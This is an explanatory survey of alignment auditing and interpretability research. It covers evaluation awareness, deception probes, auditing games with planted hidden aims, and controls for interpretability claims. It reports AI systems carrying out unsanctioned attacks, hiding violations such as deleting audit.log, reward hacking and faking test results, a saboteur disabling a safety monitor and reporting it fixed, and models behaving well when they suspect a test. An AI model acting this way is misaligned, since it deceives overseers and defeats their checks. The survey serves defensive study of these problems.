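AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model carried an unsanctioned act through to its final stage. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say nobody can confidently credit the improvement to better alignment while awareness of being tested has risen so much, though they don't claim that this awareness caused the improvement.

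A model may be more willing to attack a target it thinks is simulated, but it tends to hold back if it thinks its alignment is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, while AISI found that suspicion of an alignment test generally led models not to attack. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" would combine these two suspicions.

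AISI's caution seems right on the present evidence. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning was itself a simulation, so a model could have done well on it because it recognised an alignment test. Counting how often a model writes that it suspects a test can't rule this out, since Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested on seven evaluations without ever voicing it. A better experiment would suppress the representation of an alignment test in Opus 5.5 and rerun AISI's scenarios, with a control that suppresses an unrelated representation. Training would be the more likely explanation for the improvement if unsanctioned acts remained rare, while awareness would explain most of it if they became nearly as common as in Mythos 5.

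### Deception probes

An investigator with thousands of acts to judge can't run such experiments on each one. A quicker test is a *deception probe*, which is trained to distinguish activations during deceptive responses from those during honest ones.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

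The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat unrelated to deception, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

To judge a single act, such as the one involving audit.log, a probe has to distinguish a report that hides a violation from an honest report about deleting a large file. Comparing the agent's report with ordinary chat, such as a recipe or a holiday plan, doesn't test this. A probe that reacts to talk of rules, secrecy or wrongdoing would do very well against recipes and might be useless here. Training the probe on examples of a model deceiving on instruction adds another difficulty, because the probe may learn to detect the model's representation of the instruction, which would be absent in an agent that decides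 by itself to hide something.

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compared a monitor that read only the transcript with one that also received a deception probe's score for each token. The scores helped only slightly, but the researchers found the improvement encouraging.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Three detection methods, including some that read activations, systematically missed some kinds of lies. The methods did especially badly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied, which is when an investigator most needs an internal reading.

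### The labelling problem

All these scores depend on the examples being labelled correctly. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labelling is hard because deception depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to bring about, and a false statement alone establishes neither.

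A grader who saw only the output would label Opus 4.6's "491" in a dataset as a lie about the tool, but the model's internals suggest that it reused an answer it already had. Specialists with full access to Mythos 5 changed their label for its behavior within two months, from a sincere belief in a simulation to biased reasoning that may not have been entirely sincere. A grader that sees only the transcript can't be expected to do better. Researchers also can't use internal readings to settle the labels and then use those labels to validate the same readings.

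One reply is to look for lies instead of deception, since identifying a lie, in the sense of a statement the speaker believes is false, doesn't require a theory of the speaker's goals. Researchers can check a model's beliefs by asking it in a neutral setting. This works fairly well for facts such as capitals and currencies. It works less well for a model like Mythos 5, which gave different verdicts on the same evidence in different contexts, so its answer to a neutral question may not reveal what it believed when it acted. Looking only for lies also misses deception by true but misleading statements.

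Researchers can also train a model to pursue a hidden aim, so that they know its intent in advance. As with tools trained to read weights, a method that detects planted aims may not detect aims that arise by accident.

The work on evaluation awareness suggests a way to test a deception detector without labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew which changes should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious, even though they didn't know what it believed. Researchers could similarly keep a model's reply the same and vary whether the user already knows the truth. Deceiving a user who already knows the truth has no purpose, so the detector's score should fall in that case. Passing this test would be evidence that the detector responds to more than the wording of the reply, but a particular score still wouldn't settle whether the model intended to deceive.

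Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own. The most promising addition may be to label fewer examples and put more work into each. Suppose an agent deletes audit.log when the file contains a record of its violation, leaves the file alone when that record is already gone, and blanks the contents when deletion fails. This behaviour justifies the label "concealment" without any reading of the model's internals, so researchers could fairly use the label to test a probe. However, each label would take many reruns, and the method would not work for any model that recognises the reruns as a test and behaves well in all of them.

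## Searching a whole model for a hidden aim

The company that lost audit.log knows which act to investigate. Before it gives another model access to its servers, it will want to know whether that model has a standing aim of hiding its violations, but it will have no act to start from. The aim might affect only one conversation in a million. In an *alignment audit*, investigators search a whole model for such aims and other unwanted dispositions.

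Researchers test auditing methods on models whose aims they already know. In a blind audit, also called an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret aim, and other teams try to find out what that aim is.

### A model that tries to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden aim of their test model concerns reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers during training so that people don't have to. The chatbot learns to write whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

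Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, report that it was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that was trained in two stages. The first stage used text that included synthetic documents about an invented paper from a research group at Oxford. The invented paper lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from harmless ones, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

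The other five biases help to distinguish an aim from a collection of habits, because a model that had only picked up 47 habits would have no reason to act on those five, but a model that aims for high scores would. Marks and colleagues found that their model also did things that it believed reward models liked but that training had never reinforced. The claim about its aim therefore meets the fourth condition, which is to predict behaviour on new prompts. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports a similar result for a version built on Llama 3.3 70B, which also hid its aim from automated questioning.

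Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its aim, and three found it. Those three had access to the weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to trick the model, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model.

The three wins don't show that anyone could have read the aim from activations alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools in Anthropic's earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, the auditor can find a feature that is active while the model adds chocolate to a recipe, then look for training documents that activate the same feature.

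People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the aim in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents.

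Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to the agents' success. But the agents succeeded only with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. In a real audit, the documents that produce an aim may be extremely rare, or the aim may not come from any particular document.

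### Finding the aim without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could work without that data. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text, and gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours as documented biases of reward models, not just list the behaviours.

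Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder found features for particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but none for the idea that connects them.

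A 13% success rate can still be useful because an auditor can repeat the run. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But an auditor who didn't know the answer would need to work out which of the ten reports was right.

This NLA is a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on its own knowledge of the Oxford paper. That matters less in an audit than when judging a single act, because the auditor mainly wants to learn what the model knows and is disposed to do. But a model can know about biases without aiming to exploit them, so the auditor also needs evidence from the model's behaviour.

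The NLA descriptions also depended on the layer. At a layer just before the middle of the network, they mentioned reward models, and sometimes the Oxford study, even on generic prompts. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers knew where to look because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers.

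When agents could search the text that contained the synthetic documents, they often typed "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the NLA gave no advantage. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later stages of training. They seemed to expect the cause to be there and spent most of their searches on that data.

### Single words and direct questions

The Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words, showed a trace of the same aim. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it at the start of the model's answers. "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words, whether the prompt was a request for a banana bread recipe, a question about the model itself or "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the aim.

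Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that was trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. The researchers asked it for ordinary code, such as a program that validates credit-card numbers, and made its answer begin with "I". At that token, the readout contained words such as "secretly", "trick", "fraud" and "fake", which were almost entirely absent from a clean model's readout.

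These words had already appeared after the model trained on the documents and before any reinforcement learning. They may have been an early warning of the behaviour, or may only show that the model had learned a description of an assistant that cheats. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of deception at any stage of training, so an auditor who tested only everyday conversation would have missed it.

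Unlike the researchers, an auditor wouldn't know which words to count. In the first model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among unremarkable words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". An auditor who had a clean version of the model for comparison could spot them more easily.

Activation oracles did worse than the best earlier method on only one of Anthropic's four tasks, where clever prompting could get the model to reveal its secret. But someone who asks a question such as "What is the secret word?" already assumes that there is one. Another task involved a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. A score of 2 out of 5 counted as good on that task because it meant the oracle had identified the subject of the fine-tuning, but an auditor looking for an aim needs to learn much more than the subject.

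### Good tools that don't help the auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, or faking solutions to impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it.

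All of them then learned not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary of the work that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step. The stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

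Three of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. With *prefilling*, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. With *user sampling*, the model writes the user's message instead of its own. With *text completion*, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In the batch versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
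|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Results from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one input at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. The five tools that do raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

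Access to the model's internals helped the agent find some behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent found this in only one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with batches of prefilled answers. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. User sampling, which has the model write a user's message, worked because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

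Sheshadri and colleagues also found a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that tools which produced good evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool, as with text completion, which it never tried in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled it. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

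The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. For the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow because a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools. But their scoring is generous. A company that received ten suspicions about its model would still have to find out which, if any, was right.

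### The traces that narrow training leaves

The main objection to these experiments is that researchers gave the models their secrets by training them on narrow sets of examples, which may make the secrets unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

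*δ*(*j*) = average of [*h*(after, *j*) − *h*(before, *j*)]

Here *j* is the token's position, and "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning. The difference was related to what the model had learned, even though the texts were not. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it with its own *δ* and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

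An agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to activations did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cats, a model can reduce its error by representing cats no matter what the text is about. To test this, they reset the activations along *δ* to their values before fine-tuning. Three models that had learned false facts then became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

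Ordinary training covers many subjects, so it should leave weaker traces than narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad training for chat. Mixing unrelated text into a narrow training set also weakened the traces. When the set had equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, agents could on average name the broad subject at best, but in some models the mixing also weakened what those models learned.

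The Jacobian-lens results are open to this objection. A model that represents "reward" and "bias" while it multiplies 17 by 23 looks much like one that represents cats all the time. An aim that arose in ordinary training might be active only when relevant, so an auditor would first have to find a prompt that activates it. The objection may also help explain why internal tools helped little in auditing AuditBench's conversation-trained models, since half of their training conversations were ordinary.

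### More realistic test models

One response is to let misalignment arise as it might in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a test model and a real one have roughly the same training history, their representations should roughly match too. The model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is partly an example of this approach, because nobody directly trained its wider misbehaviour. But its training began with synthetic documents about cheating, and training on these alone was enough to make "secretly" and "trick" appear in the readout.

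In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used realistic tasks instead. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, using requests from the company's internal use of Claude. They also prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five in simulated tasks, and a researcher who didn't know which were which had two hours to examine the results.

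The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one revealing transcript, a model that had to repair a repeatedly crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's checks for misaligned behaviour and reported that the service was fixed.

The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It usually flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

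This audit relied on what the models did and wrote, not on their activations. The sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their aim, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. Treutlein and colleagues say future tests should include subtler sabotage, models that hide their aims, and models that detect when they are being tested.

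### What a clean result is worth

When an audit finds nothing, the result is only as reassuring as the audit's chance of finding an aim that is there. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden aim, and *d* the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then

chance of a hidden aim after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

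Let *p* be 10%. If *d* is 58%, the best average in AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 4.5%. If *d* is 22%, the average over all tools for the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to about 8%. An audit that detected 95% of hidden aims would lower it to about 0.6%.

Studies also need to measure false alarms. AuditBench's agent couldn't report that a model had no hidden aim, because it had to make ten guesses about every model. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models, but that is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

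Researchers have measured *d* only for planted aims, in particular models, with particular tools and investigators, so nobody knows its value for an aim that arises by accident. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. An auditor who finds nothing can report how many planted aims of a certain kind the same procedure found in similar models, but can't conclude that the model has no hidden aims.

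The company with the missing log could get a more relevant figure by planting the aim it fears in copies of its own agent. It would train several copies to hide their violations, mix plenty of ordinary data into the training, and give them to auditors along with some untouched copies. If the auditors found the aim in nearly all of the trained copies and none of the untouched ones, finding nothing in another version of the agent would be good evidence that it had no similar hidden aim. It would be weaker evidence against an aim acquired in some other way.

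## Checking an explanation and knowing what it leaves out

Suppose a probe detects "this file records a violation" in the activations just before the agent writes "rm", and subtracting the probe's direction makes the agent less likely to delete audit.log. The company's investigators conclude that the agent deleted the file to hide the violation. They shouldn't trust this explanation yet, because interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

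### Six checks

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, since a failure there can save the work of the later ones.

1. *Compare the reading with one based on the text alone.* Give the transcript, without the activations, to a simple classifier or an ordinary language model. If it detects the violation as well as the probe does, the probe's score may reflect only what the transcript says.
2. *Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels and on an untrained network.* Someone who searches dozens of layers and thousands of features for the best match will find a fairly good one by luck, and shuffled labels show how good. An untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the words in the prompt, which even random layers pass along.
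3. *Steer with random directions of equal size.* A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted agent may fail to delete a file for reasons unrelated to violations.
4. *Predict behaviour on new prompts.* The investigators should write down what the agent will do before they run it. This catches an explanation that fits only the transcript it came from.
5. *Use a second method that would fail in a different way.* An attribution graph can expose a detail that a verbalizer invented. A second verbalizer trained on the same model may well repeat it.
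6. *Measure how much of the computation the explanation covers.* If the agent preferred "audit" to "cache" by 3.0 and removing the violation direction lowers this to 2.5, the violation accounts for a sixth of the preference. It is a real cause, but perhaps not the main one.

The third check needs more than one random direction. Suppose that steering lowers the rate of deletion from 60% to 20%, and the investigators repeat the experiment with 99 random directions of the same length. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a standard formula for such comparisons:

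*p* = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well) / (1 + number of controls)

If 30 of the random directions lower the rate to 20% or less, *p* is 31/100, and the violation direction's effect is not unusual. If none does, *p* is 1/100. Even with only 20 controls, *p* can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. But random directions are easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses. A harder control is a direction for another concept that the agent plausibly represents at that point, such as "this file is large".

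### What an untrained network can score

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

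*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches on random networks, and reports some of its own. In one experiment, linear probes learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from BERT, an older language model. They did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did so well that the results from the real model were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer.

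BERT may still represent sentiment. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can often still tell whether a review contained the word "awful". In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In a third, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The token vectors of Pythia-160m, a small model, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end.

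The useful number is therefore the improvement over the untrained network. If the probe for violations is right 90% of the time on the agent and 85% of the time on a copy with random weights, most of its success doesn't depend on what the agent learned. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, because it also destroys the connection between the words and the labels. Since these controls test different things, an investigator should report which ones they used.

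### The right answer by an unusual route

A causal test can mislead even if the effect is large and no random direction reproduces it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can produce the expected answer through a path the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

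(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂ + 1 · *h*₃

Here *h*₃ copies the input to the output. The value of *h*₁ follows the input but has no effect on the output. The value of *h*₂ is always 0, though changing it would change the output.

One run has input 1 and another has input 5, so their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching *h*₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, gives the same output without changing *h*₃. The two runs differ along this direction because *h*₁ differs, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first run's activations. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the difference in *h*₁ to switch on *h*₂, which no real input does.

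Large models have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to somebody. The model normally completes them with "Mary". They searched automatically for a direction in one MLP that, when patched, would make the model favour "John".

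Patching the direction they found reduced the preference for "Mary" by 47%, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141%, so the model came to favour "John" on average. The reduction was still 128% without the part of that direction that the same MLP-based test counts as disconnected.

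Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They apply the same test to *h*₃ in the tiny network, the unit that everyone agrees does the copying. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation. They consider the effect an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's actual answer in only 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

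Their first objection is right about the test in the tiny network, which can't settle the matter alone. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in that network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden units can make the misleading direction the one that does the copying. But their argument about real models doesn't depend on that test. They argue that if the directions they call misleading were all genuine, almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain one, including MLPs that seem to contribute nothing to the task.

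Later work has turned from what to call such cases to how to recognise them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the unused routes "hidden pathways" and distinguishes interventions that switch them on from harmless ones that only produce unusual activations. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed exactly which successful interventions had relied on them.

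On a task about pronouns, two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at picking out those interventions, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions did not produce the strangest activations. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced later neurons to stay within the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This gave an AUROC of at least 0.82 when individual neurons had left their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the result was often close to chance, and more elaborate versions helped only in some models.

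Automatic searches for an effective direction were especially prone to the problem. When the planted pathways involved neurons leaving their normal ranges, 81% to 100% of the successful patches these searches found on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did so when the search had to avoid the directions that carried the genuine signal.

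In the audit.log case, the investigators should therefore be more suspicious of a direction if an algorithm chose it for its effect on the deletion. They should also patch in the whole activation from a real run on a matched prompt. If patching the whole activation has no effect but changing a single direction within it does, that direction may have opened a new route to the behaviour. It could still help prevent deletions, but it would be poor evidence about why this one happened.

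### Many perfect explanations

Even explanations that pass every test can contradict one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could enumerate its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

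Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways to find out:

- *Find the circuit, then interpret it.* They removed parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.
- *Choose a recipe, then find it in the network.* They took two candidate recipes and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each recipe.

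As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow them down to one.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the problem could be milder in models that have to use their neurons for many things at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates together, the number of explanations fell, but adding more than four gates made little further difference. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, though nobody can count all the valid circuits in a large model.

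One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists work with two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets an investigator predict and control a model, the existence of another explanation that works equally well is no reason to discard it. Méloux and colleagues think this reply also largely resolves the dispute over patching, since Wu and colleagues defend their method partly on the grounds that it is useful for prediction and control.

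The strength of this reply depends on whether the rival explanations continue to make the same predictions. If two circuits would lead to the same actions on every prompt, it doesn't matter to the company which one recognises a violation. But it matters a great deal whether the agent wanted this particular record gone or wants all its violations to stay secret, because both explanations predict the deletion of audit.log, but only the second predicts that the agent would lie to an auditor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, then asking richer questions to distinguish between them. In its small example with two redundant pathways, preferring the simplest circuit didn't help, but intervening on single components did. The corresponding step here is to give the agent a chance to lie to an auditor.

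### Why absence is harder to show

An investigator can use a few well-tested cases to establish that an agent has an aim. To establish that it has no hidden aim, they would have to rule one out on every prompt the agent might receive and in every part of its activations. The available tests are also less help here, because an investigator has to find a candidate aim before they can weaken it and see whether the behaviour changes.

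Natural language autoencoders explain at most about 80% of the variance in activations, so their descriptions miss at least a fifth of it. Much of the missing variance may be unimportant, but the Jacobian-lens experiments showed that a component's size is a poor guide to its influence.

Raising the figure wouldn't solve the problem, because it is an average over many tokens. Suppose that an aim to hide violations is active at one token in a million, and that its contribution there is as large as the typical squared distance of an activation from the mean. A tool that misses the aim completely then adds only about one millionth to its unexplained share:

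unexplained share ≈ 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 0.0001%

A tool that explained 99.99% of the variance could still miss that aim entirely. A lower average error makes a tool better for most purposes, but it doesn't limit how much the tool can miss in the rare case that matters.

Models can partly influence their internal states, for instance when prompted to think about something or to ignore it. A reading that shows nothing wrong therefore deserves less trust when the model might have a reason to produce it.

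The best available response is to test what a method can detect. Before drawing conclusions from the low rate of hidden pathways in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, Liu and Chen ran the same check on pathways they had planted. As with the planted aims in auditing games, the result applies only to things that resemble what the researchers planted.

### The disappointment with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were the most popular attempt to describe everything in an activation. If they had worked as hoped, an investigator could have checked a complete list of features for concealment. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, and in March 2025 it published negative results on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent in prompts.

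In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they had expected a probe built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because it would depend on harmful intent itself and not on accidents of the training examples. This prediction seems to have been largely false. The team also got poor results when it used sparse autoencoders for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

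A readable probe on the autoencoder's features can do worse than an ordinary probe because it can use only what the autoencoder has kept, while an ordinary probe can use the whole activation. If some of the evidence for harmful intent is in the reconstruction error, the readable probe can't use it.

Nanda and colleagues also blame the way they measured progress. They had compared autoencoders by how accurately each one reconstructed activations with a given number of features. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great result, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error made possible. The researchers think they would have learned faster by testing whether the features helped with a real task and comparing them with simpler methods.

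Sparse autoencoders now have a narrower use. Nanda and colleagues still consider them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, as in the AuditBench model whose features led the agent to AI policy. But natural language autoencoders can also be used for discovery, and they helped auditing agents more than sparse autoencoders did when the training data wasn't available. For a concept an investigator can already name, such as harmful intent, an ordinary probe is the sensible first choice.

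### How complete must the understanding be?

These disappointments contributed to a change of direction at two of the largest interpretability teams. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to "pragmatic interpretability". They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach, though they didn't rule it out or ask others to stop pursuing it.

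Under the new approach, researchers choose a safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the chain of thought, and according to the same post, they should design new ones only if these fail. The post's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers learned something important about the model without a full account of how it works. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

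A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's main goal had been to break models into interpretable components and explain how these interact. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at a higher level than individual components. Lindsey's reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the people investigating these incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, before a complete theory is available.

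Other researchers still want the full account. Cammarata does because he thinks most neurons are already legible, and Leo Gao has set out an "ambitious vision" of understanding networks from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* says that both camps get something important right and that both miss something. It praises the pragmatists for testing their ideas against real behaviour and data.

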